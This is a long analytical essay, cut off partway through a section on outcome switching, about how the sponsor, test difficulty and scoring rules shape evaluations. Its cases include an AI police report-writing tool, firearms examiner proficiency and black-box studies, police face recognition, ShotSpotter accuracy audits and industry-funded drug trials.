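The police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months in 2024 and decided not to keep it. According to the digital rights group EFF, the deputy chief said they had hoped it would save significant time, but it had not, partly because officers had to review the drafts. Manchester also stopped using the product in 2024, Techdirt reports.

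In England, Paul Walley and Helen Glasspoole-Bird evaluated a different tool, which Hertfordshire Constabulary was piloting to turn interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the tool's statements were harder to read than officers' statements and sometimes contained invented details. The tool also added 18.5 minutes per incident, according to Adams's summary, published by the ACLU, a civil liberties group.

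Studies of report quality have reached different conclusions depending on who ran them. In Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, 24 outside experts blindly rated 59 narratives written by officers alone and 59 written by officers using Draft One. The Draft One narratives scored higher on terminology and coherence and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. Axon selected the narratives from its customers' data and did not ask the experts to rate accuracy.

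Adams and other researchers later asked 92 police supervisors to rate 80 reports from a randomised trial, again without knowing which were AI-assisted. The supervisors saw no overall difference in quality but thought the AI-assisted reports seemed less accurate (p = 0.038). One result of that size among six measures is modest evidence, and Axon's two favourable results among five (p = 0.033 and 0.019) call for similar caution. The clearest difference between the studies is that only the later one asked about accuracy.

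These trials tested early versions of tools that depend on fast-improving language models, so their results are weak evidence of how much time a current version would save. Users' estimates are also unreliable, and better models will not necessarily fix that.

### What separates the critical studies from the flattering ones

These evaluations differ most clearly in whether they measured outcomes or relied on users' reports. The Michigan researchers compared alerts with medical records, and the Manchester researchers used timestamps. The cross-government Copilot trial and the Fort Collins testimonial relied on what users said. Measuring outcomes can show that a product performs poorly even if its users like it. The findings aren't always negative, though, and the revised sepsis model did well when hospitals measured it.

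To evaluate a product, a deployer needs data that the supplier doesn't control. Manchester's timestamps came from a records system made by another company. EFF argues that Axon's design of Draft One leaves police chiefs and researchers no meaningful way to audit its use, so the department might have learned much less from the product's own data. The Department for Business and Trade got its usage figures from Microsoft's dashboard, which did not show how much each person used Copilot.

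The stage of purchase matters less in these cases than the incentives would suggest. Manchester and Anchorage were only trying out Draft One and could easily drop it, which fits the idea that buyers are most critical before they commit. But the cross-government Copilot study was also a trial and produced the most favourable result, while Michigan criticised a model that it went on using for years.

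It probably helped that most of the researchers in Michigan and Manchester had academic careers, so they could publish in journals and a bad result for the supplier did not threaten their jobs. But academic careers create their own bias, because a study that overturns a bold marketing claim attracts more attention than one that finds a small benefit. Registering the analysis in advance limits this bias, though in Manchester the most informative results came from outside the registered plan. Outside researchers are not essential. The civil servants at the Department for Business and Trade evaluated their own employer's trial and still published results that cast doubt on their colleagues' diaries.

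These few cases cannot establish how often customers' studies flatter the product. They are public partly because they were surprising, and many deployers never produce a study. Hospitals commonly adopt sepsis models without testing them locally, according to Wong and colleagues. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) reports that two US police departments routinely used a system for analysing body-camera audio without assessing its accuracy. Other deployers may have run tests and kept the results to themselves. Estimating a rate would require a list of evaluations drawn up before anyone knew the results, including the unpublished ones.

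## Test conditions: how hard the test is and who takes it

An evaluator learns little from a test that almost any product would pass, even if they measure outcomes carefully. Suppose a buyer thinks a product is equally likely to work or fail. If 90% of working products and 20% of failing ones pass a demanding test, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and raises the probability that the product works to 82%. If the test is easy, and 99% of working products and 80% of failing ones pass, the ratio is 1.24 and the probability rises to 55%.

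Even if the results were independent, the buyer would need about seven passes on the easy test to learn as much as from one pass on the demanding test. Results are rarely independent, because a product that handles one set of easy cases will probably handle the next. A failure is more informative on the easy test, where it lowers the probability to about 5%, compared with 11% on the demanding one. An easy test is therefore a reasonable way to screen out grossly incompetent products, but a long run of passes is weak evidence of how a product will handle hard cases.

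### Tests that laboratories buy

Crime laboratories must give their staff regular proficiency tests to keep their accreditation, and they buy the tests from outside providers. A major provider, Collaborative Testing Services (CTS), shipped more than 14,000 tests to laboratories in 2015. In slides for the US National Commission on Forensic Science, the company wrote that "easy tests are favored by the community" and also wrote "high stakes testing". *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that the president of CTS has also acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier.

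Customers have also asked for harder tests. CTS's *AFTE PTRC Report Statement* (2024) mentions common feedback that proficiency tests are not challenging enough to judge people's ability. Both accounts may be true, since a laboratory can want harder tests in general without wanting its own staff to fail one.

CTS knows which gun fired each bullet in its firearms tests, but it mostly scores by consensus, counting the most common answer as correct. One reason is that some laboratories forbid their examiners to rule out a gun of the same general type, however different the fine marks look, while others allow it. There is also no agreed measure of how similar two sets of marks must be for an examiner to call them a match.

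Consensus scoring gives the provider a reason to avoid hard items. If examiners split over a sample, there is no consensus to score against, and CTS notes that people then blame the test design or see the result as an indictment of the profession. They may consider the sample poor even if it is true to the original. A provider that wants to avoid such complaints will choose samples that most examiners get right. Scurich and Albright report that error rates on CTS firearms tests are generally 1% or less. Examiners cite these rates in court as evidence of their skill, although CTS states that its tests do not establish error rates for the industry.

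### CTS test 23-5262

Spiral grooves inside a gun barrel mark every bullet that passes through it. The calibre and the number, width and direction of the grooves are "class characteristics", which many guns share. Examiners look under a microscope for finer scratches that they believe come from one particular gun, then report an identification, an elimination or an inconclusive result.

In October 2023 CTS released a harder test than usual. Each set contained three bullets that CTS described as test shots from a suspect's pistol, a CZ 75, and four bullets supposedly from a crime scene. None of the four came from the suspect's pistol. Three came from a CZ 40B with the same class characteristics, and the fourth came from a Desert Eagle, whose grooves have a different shape, so it should have been easy to eliminate. *Report of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners Proficiency Test*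 (2024), written by a committee of AFTE, the examiners' professional association, gives the results for 280 respondents.

| Crime-scene bullet | Gun that fired it | Identification (false) | Inconclusive | Elimination (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 2 | CZ 40B | 20.4% | 48.2% | 31.4% |
| Item 3 | CZ 40B | 18.2% | 48.9% | 32.9% |
| Item 4 | Desert Eagle | 0.4% | 1.1% | 98.2% |
| Item 5 | CZ 40B | 18.9% | 48.2% | 32.9% |

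In proficiency tests from 1978 to 1991, the overall false positive rate was 1.1%. In this CTS test, about 19% of the answers on the three CZ 40B bullets were false identifications, and 61 respondents (22%) made at least one. CTS accepted both eliminations and inconclusives as correct. The set contained no true match, so an examiner could have passed by answering "inconclusive" to every hard item, and the test could not show whether examiners would recognise a real match.

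Only 9.2% of the 195 US respondents made a false identification on at least one of the three hard bullets, compared with 51.2% of the 84 from other countries. The share was 8.4% among the 191 respondents who let CTS send their results to either of two accreditation bodies, and 64% among 50 whose accreditation CTS could not establish. However, CTS cannot tell whether everyone who submits answers is a practising examiner. Because each respondent judged three hard bullets, the 9.2% figure implies that between 3% and 9% of US answers on those bullets were false identifications. AFTE accepts that even the US results were out of line with earlier tests.

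### Why the examiners reported false matches

The AFTE committee found no sign that CTS had mixed up the samples, but it did find that the bullets from the suspect's pistol carried few clear marks. When a committee member scanned ten sets in three dimensions, those bullets scored only slightly more similar to one another than to bullets from the other gun. The three CZ 40B bullets clearly resembled each other in some sets but not in others, so examiners who took the same numbered test faced different levels of difficulty.

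CTS had some warning, because three laboratories tried the test before its release and eight of their nine answers on the CZ 40B bullets were inconclusive. One laboratory said it was the hardest proficiency test it had ever received, but also that it was more like casework than usual.

Poor marks on a bullet are a good reason to answer "inconclusive" but not to report a match. AFTE attributes many of the false matches to pressures and assumptions from outside the evidence. One US examiner compared the bullets for 32 hours over 45 days and intended to report all three as inconclusive. Three days before the deadline, the laboratory changed its quality manual to say that inconclusive answers on proficiency tests were "unexpected results", which the laboratory had to report to the accreditation body. The examiner took this to mean that only a definite answer would pass and chose identification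 as the nearest definite answer. A colleague who checked the work was also hesitant but agreed.

In AFTE's survey, 13 respondents had wrongly identified item 2. Eight of them said they had relied on something besides the marks, and five of those eight had assumed the test must contain a match. AFTE also concluded that some examiners had mistaken a few coincidental scratches for real agreement. But only 15 respondents admitted to a false identification, so the survey gives only a rough idea of why other examiners erred.

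Scurich and Albright object that AFTE concentrates on individual examiners' mistakes and overlooks faults in the test and the discipline. They argue that examiners may expect a match even more strongly in casework, where investigators sometimes send a form asking them to match certain bullets to a certain gun. They also criticise checks by colleagues who already know the first examiner's answer. One experienced examiner's false match passed such a check without discussion.

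This criticism is persuasive about what the test exposed, but it doesn't establish that the error rate in casework is 19%. Scurich and Albright point out that nobody has shown how the difficulty of CTS samples compares with that of real cases, and that pooling answers from unequal test sets makes little sense. AFTE also rejects an industry-wide rate, partly because laboratories investigate errors and retrain people, which should make a repeat less likely. That argument depends on tests being hard enough to reveal the errors. The experienced examiner had taken CTS tests since 1998 without giving a wrong answer until this one.

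### Volunteers and missing answers

Courts also hear about black-box studies, which usually report low error rates. One of the largest, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2023), estimated false positive rates of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, based on 8,640 comparisons by 173 examiners. The FBI ran the study with Ames Laboratory, a US government research laboratory. FBI examiners use the method in criminal cases, so the FBI was evaluating a practice it already relied on, though it left its own staff out of the study to avoid a conflict of interest.

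The researchers describe the test as challenging. Not every bullet had a match in the set, some of the bullets and cartridge cases were steel, and up to 850 shots separated the samples from one gun. Participants also had no colleague to check their answers. Easy samples therefore don't obviously explain the low error rates, but the choice of participants might.

Participants in forensic black-box studies are volunteers, as Khan and Carriquiry (2023) note in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*. The FBI/Ames study also accepted only AFTE members who worked in accredited public crime laboratories in the US, which courts do not require of experts. Of 60 firearms experts whom Khan and Carriquiry looked up in a legal database, only 38% were both AFTE members and public employees. Those 60 were not a representative sample either, but the comparison makes it doubtful that the study's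 participants resembled the experts whom juries hear. This could matter a lot, since respondents with known accreditation made far fewer errors on the CTS test.

Many volunteers then fail to finish. In the FBI/Ames study, at least 32% of the examiners who agreed to take part returned no answers, and Khan and Carriquiry estimate that the rest left about 35% of the bullet comparisons blank across all stages of the study. The missing answers matter because they may not be random. Examiners may be more likely to skip comparisons they are unsure of, just as students skip hard exam questions. If so, the published error rate covers mainly the comparisons that examiners found easy.

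A study of palm prints, which released more of its data, provides some evidence of this. Participants who worked outside the US made half of its false positives, though they were 18% of the active participants. They also made up 29% of those who left more than half of their items blank, compared with 19% of the examiners in the analysis (p = 0.049). Examiners from unaccredited laboratories showed a similar pattern (p = 0.031), but two other traits linked to errors did not. The evidence is weak because four traits were tested and these p-values are close to the usual cut-off.

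To illustrate the possible effect, Khan and Carriquiry simulated a study in which examiners skipped 87% of the items they would have got wrong. The simulation's observed false positive rate was 0.7%, as in the real study, but would have been 3.6% with all answers included. They do not offer 3.6% as an estimate, and data that the FBI/Ames researchers released later did not fit the simulation, because all the real false positives came from examiners who had answered every item. The release left out the skipped items, so outsiders cannot tell whether those were harder.

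Volunteers also know that they are taking a test. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports that examiners answer "inconclusive" in about 20% of routine cases but in more than half of comparisons in some studies. The article also describes a disputed analysis of blind tests in Houston, which found that examiners tended to answer "inconclusive" more often when they spotted the test samples.

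Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, reviewed 28 studies and found that none had a demonstrably representative sample of examiners, guns and ammunition. None handled missing answers adequately, except some small studies that had no missing data. They conclude that the error rates of firearms examiners remain unknown, and that combining the studies cannot solve the problem because they share the same flaws.

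*Towards cumulative forensic science* (Chin, Growns and colleagues, 2026), a reply, argues that a study with one of these flaws can still contribute to a body of evidence, as long as the body as a whole avoids them. This is sensible, since a study of volunteers, for instance, can still show which samples cause trouble. But the reply acknowledges that the existing body of research does not appear to have avoided the flaws, so it gives no reason to trust the low error rates that examiners cite in court.

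### Guns, ammunition and damage

Even with a perfect sample of examiners, the result would depend on which guns the test used. The FBI/Ames study included 27 Beretta pistols of one model. When examiners compared cartridge cases from different guns, they correctly reported an elimination in 26% to 86% of comparisons, depending on which Beretta was involved.

A study with few guns could therefore get a low error rate through a lucky or careful choice of weapons. The FBI/Ames researchers gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 1.6% for false positives on cartridge cases, but did not allow for differences between the 37 guns used. Cuellar and colleagues calculate that allowing for those differences would widen the interval to include rates of 18% or more. They used the number of guns and the overall error rate, not how errors actually varied from gun to gun, so a fuller analysis might rule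 out such high rates. Even so, thousands of comparisons can give false reassurance if they come from only a few dozen weapons.

NIST, the US standards agency, and Noblis, a non-profit research company, ran a study that deliberately varied the test conditions. Neither organisation sells firearms examinations or relies on them to win cases. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners*, Hicklin, Parks and colleagues had 49 practising examiners make 3,156 comparisons of bullets, some of them damaged, from various guns and types of ammunition.

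*Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (Bullet Black Box Working Group, 2025) reports that all the false identifications involved bullets of the same calibre with the same number and width of grooves. Almost all the false eliminations came from comparing two types of ammunition fired from the same gun. Examiners gave more inconclusive answers for damaged bullets and for bullets from older Glock 17 pistols, whose barrels have rounded rather than sharp-edged grooves. Two of the 49 examiners made more than half of the false identifications, so including or leaving out those two could have changed the false positive rate by a factor of two.

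The working group, most of whose members are firearms examiners, warns against quoting any overall error rate from the study because the rate depends on an arbitrary mix of guns, ammunition and damage. It notes that examiners would probably have reached many more correct conclusions if the researchers had used only one brand of bullet and a Ruger P95D pistol. As a hypothetical example, if examiners made false identifications in 0.2% of easy comparisons and 5% of hard ones, a study with 95% easy comparisons would report a rate of about 0.4%. A study with equal numbers of each would report 2.6%, even if the examiners were equally skilled in both studies.

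The NIST-Noblis participants were also volunteers, and the study was too small to give precise rates for any combination of gun and ammunition. But its approach of reporting results for each level of difficulty would suit a laboratory validating DNA software or a hospital testing an alarm. Readers can apply such results to their own mix of cases, while an overall average depends on the mix used in the test.

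Richard Gutierrez, a law professor who wrote briefs on this subject for a public defender's office, argues in *Bowling with Bumper Rails* that examiners have produced low error rates only by avoiding challenging comparisons. The results of test 23-5262 support part of his argument, but the hard conditions in the FBI/Ames study give reason to doubt that easy samples explain every low rate.

### The rival drug and its dose

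In a drug trial, the company that pays can make the test easier by choosing a weak comparator. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) examined this in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, a review of head-to-head trials of newer antipsychotic drugs. Of the 42 reports they found, 33 had drug company funding. They hid the drugs' names and doses in the abstracts of these reports and asked two physicians, who did not know the sponsors, to judge which drug had done better.

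The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of the studies. When rival makers each tested the same pair of drugs, each maker's trials tended to favour its own product. Two drugs can't each be better than the other for the same patients at the same doses, so something other than the drugs' merits must have influenced the results.

The rival drug's dose is one likely influence. If it is too low, the drug will seem ineffective, and if it is too high or rises too quickly, side effects may drive patients out of the trial. Recruiting patients whom the rival drug has already failed to help also puts that drug at a disadvantage. Heres and colleagues found possible bias in dosing and patient selection, as well as in the statistics and wording of the reports, though they considered most of it subtle. Companies may also have published their favourable trials more readily, so the 90% figure does not measure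 the effect of trial design alone.

The commissioners here made the drugs, but deployers also choose what to compare a product with. A hospital that compares a new sepsis alarm with no alarm could get a good result even if the product is worse than its competitors.

### Face recognition in tests and on the street

British police forces have commissioned several tests of face recognition. In live use, a camera films people walking past, and software compares each face with a watchlist of wanted people. It gives each comparison a similarity score and alerts officers if the score passes a threshold.

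The error rates depend heavily on the conditions. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people. A longer watchlist gives the software more chances to mistake a passer-by for someone on it. Poor light, an awkward angle or an old custody photograph can make a correct match less likely. A test with sharp photographs, a short watchlist and a well-chosen threshold may give a much better result than an ordinary deployment.

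In August 2021 the Metropolitan Police won Home Office funding to test face recognition in operational conditions (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). The laboratory, which is the UK's measurement institute, carried out the work, and South Wales Police also took part. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* explains that both forces already knew from NIST's tests that their algorithm performed well, but wanted to learn how it performed in the field. A deployer therefore commissioned the test, and the evaluator neither made nor used the product.

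At the threshold of 0.6, the live system detected 89% of the test subjects who were on the watchlist. With 10,000 people on the watchlist, it gave a false alert for about 1 in 6,000 passers-by, and with 1,000 people, for about 1 in 60,000. Differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant at this threshold, but at lower ones the system raised false alerts disproportionately often for Black people. A police force could therefore cite a favourable result for one threshold while using another where it no longer holds.

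An earlier study, *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019), gave a far worse impression. Researchers from the University of Essex observed six of the force's ten live trials. Davies (2019) reported that the software produced 42 matches, and that the researchers could say with "absolute confidence" that eight were correct. The widely quoted claim that the system was wrong 81% of the time comes from this result, and it counts every unverified match as wrong. Officers stopped 22 of the people flagged, and 14 of them were not the person the software had matched them to, an error rate of 64% among those stopped.

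These percentages are shares of alerts, while the laboratory's 1 in 6,000 is a share of passers-by, so they do not necessarily conflict. Suppose 60,000 people walk past a camera that has the laboratory's error rates and a watchlist of 10,000. The camera will raise about 10 false alerts. If 20 people in the crowd are on the watchlist, it will also raise about 18 correct alerts, so 36% of alerts will be false. If only two people in the crowd are on the watchlist, about 85% of alerts will be false. The software may also have improved in the several years between the two studies.

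Each method can detect things the other would miss. The National Physical Laboratory knew which of its test subjects were on the watchlist and could count those the software failed to identify. Observers in the street could not do that, but they could see what happened when officers acted on an alert. Davies reports that Scotland Yard, the force's headquarters, had commissioned the Essex study. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports that the force nevertheless attacked the findings.

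In December 2025 the government published the laboratory's tests of another kind of face recognition, in which police search stored photographs for a suspect. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) covers the Cognitec algorithm that police forces use to search the Police National Database. For people who were not in the database, the algorithm returned a false match in 0.04% of searches if they were white, 4.0% if Asian and 5.5% if Black, according to figures reported by Tom Quinn. An average over a mostly white set of test subjects would have hidden most of this problem.

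The Home Office commissioned the test "as the provider of the system", the policing minister Sarah Jones told Parliament (Jones (2025), in *Police*). It provides the database to police forces but did not make the algorithm. The forces had successfully lobbied to keep using a version known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The more accurate version used a higher threshold, so the forces were in effect choosing more leads and accepting more false matches. An independent evaluator can measure the errors at each threshold, but the deployer still decides which threshold to use.

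The laboratory has also tested an Idemia algorithm for the Home Office and police bodies, who intended to use it in a new national matching service. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) describes that work. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* describes the laboratory's test of a live system from Corsight, also for police bodies. This much repeat business might give the laboratory a reason to please its clients, as the auditors in Gujarat had, but its damaging findings on the Cognitec algorithm are some evidence that it doesn't try to please them.

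In a statement quoted by Eastern Eye, the Home Office said the replacement algorithm had "no statistically significant bias" and would undergo further testing in early 2026. How reassuring that finding is depends on the size of the test. If 300 searches for people from one ethnic group produced no false matches, the true rate for that group could still be as high as 1%. Police may use the system thousands of times, so a test would need many more searches in each group to rule out a difference that matters.

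## Metrics: what is counted as an error or a success

After a test is over, someone still has to decide which answers count as errors. In the FBI/Ames study of firearms examiners, that decision can raise the error rate for bullets from different guns from under 1% to 66%, even though the answers are the same.

### One set of answers, three error rates

The FBI had an interest in a low error rate. In *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons*, an early version of the paper on the firearms study, Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021) mention research that the FBI Laboratory began in 2006 "to strengthen the admissibility of pattern evidence examination decisions". The FBI initiated the firearms study, provided most of the money, fired the guns and co-wrote the paper. Ames Laboratory sent out the samples and ran the test.

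Half of the study's 8,640 comparisons involved bullets and half cartridge cases. The false positive rate is calculated from the roughly two-thirds of comparisons in which the samples came from different guns.

| Samples from different guns | Bullets | Cartridge cases |
|---|---|---|
| Identification (false) | 20 | 26 |
| Inconclusive | 1,861 | 1,434 |
| Elimination (true) | 961 | 1,375 |
| Total | 2,842 | 2,835 |
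| False identifications as a share of all answers | 0.70% | 0.92% |
| False identifications as a share of conclusive answers | 2.04% | 1.86% |
| Error rate if inconclusives count as errors | 66.2% | 51.5% |

The totals leave out about 90 sets that examiners called unsuitable or did not answer clearly. *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) gives the same three rates.

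The published rates, 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases, follow the first rule. They differ slightly from the simple percentages because the researchers used a model with a separate error rate for each examiner. The adjustment was sensible because 139 of the 173 examiners made no errors on bullets, while one wrongly identified 4 of the 18 different-gun sets they compared.

### The case for each rule

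The FBI researchers argue in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet, so the answer can't be false. Dirt, corrosion, a hard metal surface or the force of impact can leave a bullet with too few marks to support an answer. Examiners who say so avoid guessing, and the researchers describe inconclusives as a check against bad identifications.

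This rule has the same weakness as CTS's scoring, since an examiner could avoid every error by always answering "inconclusive". Giving that answer more often, even if not always, also helps an examiner's score. *A call for open science in forensics* points out that examiners set their own thresholds for an inconclusive, and that these thresholds directly affect their measured accuracy.

Courts mostly hear the false positive rate, in which an inconclusive has the same effect as a correct elimination. Some defenders of the FBI's approach say that it still gives no credit for inconclusives. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Reply to Kukucka* about a handwriting study by the FBI and Noblis, in which inconclusives lowered the rate of correct answers. The firearms paper reports that rate too, and examiners correctly eliminated only 33.8% of the bullets from different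 guns.

The second rule leaves out inconclusives. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which reviewed forensic methods in 2016, recommended it for rates given to juries, because the evidence against a defendant is usually a conclusive answer. Two prosecutors quote this advice with approval in Scientific American's *Firearm Forensics Has Proven Reliable in the Courtroom. And in the Lab*, but they then cite the FBI/Ames rate of less than 1%, which comes from the first rule, instead of the rate of about 2% under the rule they endorse.

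Under the third rule, an inconclusive answer counts as an error because the two bullets either came from the same gun or did not, and the examiner failed to say which. The resulting 66% error rate measures how often the whole process fails to clear a gun that didn't fire the bullet. It is not the rate of false accusations, because an inconclusive answer doesn't identify anyone's gun as the source. Such an answer can still hurt a defendant who would have benefited from an elimination.

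Dorfman and Valliant accept that most inconclusives in real cases reflect the limits of the evidence, but they are concerned that examiners who know they are being tested may say "inconclusive" where they would have reported a match in a real case. They therefore treat inconclusives as potential errors, which puts the error rate for bullets between 0.7% and 66%.

That range is probably much too wide. Examiners could choose from three grades of inconclusive, and only 268 of the 1,861 inconclusives on different-gun bullets leaned towards a match. If all 268 had been identifications, the false positive rate would have been about 10%. That assumption is still extreme, though some answers in the other two grades might also have changed.

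### Why examiners avoid eliminations

If examiners answered "inconclusive" only because the marks were poor, they should do so about as often for bullets from the same gun as for bullets from different guns. In the FBI/Ames study, they did so for 20.5% of same-gun bullets and 65.5% of different-gun bullets. Smith and Wells (2024) found the same imbalance in a large set of cartridge-case comparisons and concluded that some examiners had answered "inconclusive" despite almost certainly knowing that the cases did not match.

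One participant quoted by Chumbley and colleagues was "very hesitant to eliminate" a sample despite feeling "very confident they were not fired in the same firearm". The examiner didn't know how many shots separated the samples, and a barrel's marks can change with use. Other participants wanted the gun so they could fire more test shots. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but they have little to do with how clear the marks are. Laboratories barred only 7% of the examiners from making eliminations based on fine marks, too few to explain the gap.

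Dorfman and Valliant report that when examiners unknowingly re-examined bullets fired from different guns, they chose the same category as before only 64.7% of the time. Dorfman and Valliant also describe a Dutch-led comparison in which an algorithm had no inconclusives and an error rate of 1.25%, while examiners found 28.2% of a subset inconclusive. That test used one type of mark from one model of gun, so it can't show how many inconclusives in other studies were avoidable.

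A laboratory can allow "inconclusive" as an answer and still check whether examiners overuse it. *Blind testing in firearms* describes a laboratory where examiners must record the reason for each inconclusive, and a second examiner agrees or disagrees. Biedermann, Budowle and Champod, in a declaration for the prosecution quoted by Scurich and John, would report inconclusives in a separate statistic, which is easy to produce now. Scurich and John reply that a study must also establish which samples warranted that answer. There is currently no agreed way to do this.

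A likelihood ratio avoids much of this dispute because it doesn't require classifying an inconclusive answer as right or wrong. Examiners identified 76.6% of the same-gun bullets and 0.7% of the different-gun ones, so an identification was about 109 times as likely if the bullets came from the same gun. An inconclusive was about 3 times as likely if they came from different guns, so a jury that treated it as neutral would ignore some evidence for the defence. The study's other problems, including its volunteer sample, also affect these ratios, and badly damaged bullets in real cases would probably make inconclusives less informative. But the ratios use all the answers, and anyone can calculate them because the FBI researchers published the full counts.

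### How ShotSpotter reached 97%

Police forces use the ShotSpotter system to detect gunfire. Microphones around a neighbourhood pick up loud bangs, and software works out where each came from. An employee of the supplier then listens to the recording and decides, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police. The supplier was also called ShotSpotter but now trades as SoundThinking.

ShotSpotter commissioned the consultancy Edgeworth Analytics to check its claim of 97% accuracy. *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) covers 672,496 alerts from 2019 to 2021 and found an accuracy of 97.69%, with false alerts making up 0.36%.

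Both figures depend on police customers reporting errors. When a customer complains about a false alert, a missed shooting or a location more than 25 metres out, the company reviews the incident and decides whether an error occurred. An alert that nobody complains about counts as correct. The auditors compared the company's records with samples of the monthly scorecards it sends to customers and recalculated the percentages. Their report does not mention any check of the recordings or of what officers found at the scene.

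ShotSpotter (2021) said that the 97% figure came directly from police departments, not from its sales or marketing staff. The police do submit the complaints, but the company decides whether each one counts as an error.

The auditors examined one weakness in this method, which is that customers vary a great deal in how often they report errors. When the auditors removed the tenth of customers who reported least, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But this only compares customers with one another. An officer who arrives at an empty street usually can't tell whether someone fired a gun there, and if officers everywhere don't report such alerts as errors, removing the customers who report least will not reveal the problem.

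### Counting confirmed shootings

City watchdogs based their counts on what police found. On its own initiative, the Chicago Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). Police recorded a likely gun-related crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of the 41,830 with any recorded outcome.

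The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* used a broader test, which counted an alert as a confirmed shooting if police found a gun, ballistic evidence, video, a victim or an eyewitness, made an arrest, or had a 911 call reporting a shooting. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 122 (13%) and judged 47 (5%) unfounded, for example because the noise was firecrackers. The other 771 (82%) were unconfirmed. In the other months sampled, the confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20%.

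| | Who ordered it | What counts as a success | Alerts with no evidence either way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edgeworth Analytics | Supplier | No error reported by police and accepted by the supplier | Correct | 97.7% |
| Chicago Office of Inspector General | City watchdog | Police record a likely gun-related crime | Not a success | 9.1% |
| New York City Comptroller | City auditor | Police have evidence or a report of a shooting | Not a success | 13% |

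None of these is the true accuracy rate. The New York figures give a rough range for that city and month, from 5% of alerts being false if every unconfirmed alert was real gunfire to 87% if none was. Even the lower figure is about 14 times the supplier's 0.36%, though the two cover different places and years. The range also assumes that officers classified the other alerts correctly, but a 911 caller can mistake the same firecracker for a gunshot.

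New York's police department, which is the customer here, used yet another denominator. Its contract requires a score of at least 90% on this formula:

alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

False alerts raise the score because they count as alerts sent. In February 2022 the system sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, for a score of 78%. Another 165 alerts for firecrackers would have raised the score to 90%. There is no sign that the company did this, and a customer would probably notice, but a buyer shouldn't base payment on a formula that rewards false alerts.

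### The company's reply

SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* objects that a lack of physical evidence doesn't make an alert false. Officers may arrive late or have little time to search, the shooter may pick up the casings, and witnesses may leave. It adds that police would stop relying on the system if it kept sending them to dead ends, and that in Chicago the system alerted them to over 800 more gunshot victims than 911 callers did. The New York police make a similar objection to the Comptroller's figures, which record only what officers knew after the first investigation. The department doesn't track how many shootings it confirms later.

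The point about missing evidence is correct, so Chicago's 9.1% cannot be read as a false alert rate of about 90%. But the company also argues that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire. That argument is circular, because the dispute is about whether the software and the reviewer classified the sound correctly.

The audit firm, Edgeworth Economics, also treats missing evidence inconsistently. Its *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* calls it "baseless and misleading" to measure accuracy by the lack of a police report, but its own audit counts an alert as accurate when the police don't complain. Neither a missing report nor a missing complaint shows what made the noise.

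A fairer test would compare the 13% rate with how often police confirm a shooting after an ordinary 911 call. If the two rates are similar, the low figure reflects the difficulty of finding evidence more than the quality of the product. Researchers at Duke University could not make this comparison in Fayetteville, North Carolina, because the data lacked outcomes for 911 calls, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation*.

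### What known shots would add

Testers could resolve more of the dispute by making the noises themselves. If they fire guns at recorded times and places, they can count how many shots the system misses and measure how far off its locations are. To measure false alerts, they also need to set off firecrackers and make other loud bangs without telling the staff who review the recordings. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) rejects the claim that the company has never published results from validation testing. Buyers should check whether any such test included harmless noises, since a test with only gunshots can't produce a false positive.

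As with face recognition, the share of false alerts in everyday use would still depend on local conditions. If the system sends alerts for 95% of gunshots and 2% of firecrackers, about 10% of its alerts will be false in a month with 100 gunshots and 500 firecrackers. In a holiday month with 100 gunshots and 10,000 firecrackers, about 68% will be false. A city would have to combine the test results with an estimate of how often each noise occurs there.

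### Changing the outcome after a drug trial

A drug company can also choose a favourable metric after seeing the results. In this practice, called outcome switching, the company names the main outcomes in the trial's protocol, then emphasises different ones in the published paper.

In a well-known example, Study 329, SmithKline Beecham (now part of GSK) paid for a trial of its antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents with major depression. Each patient took paroxetine, an older drug called imipramine or a placebo for eight weeks. The protocol's two main outcomes were the average fall in score on a standard depression scale and the share of patients who responded, meaning that their score had at least halved or had dropped to 8 or below.

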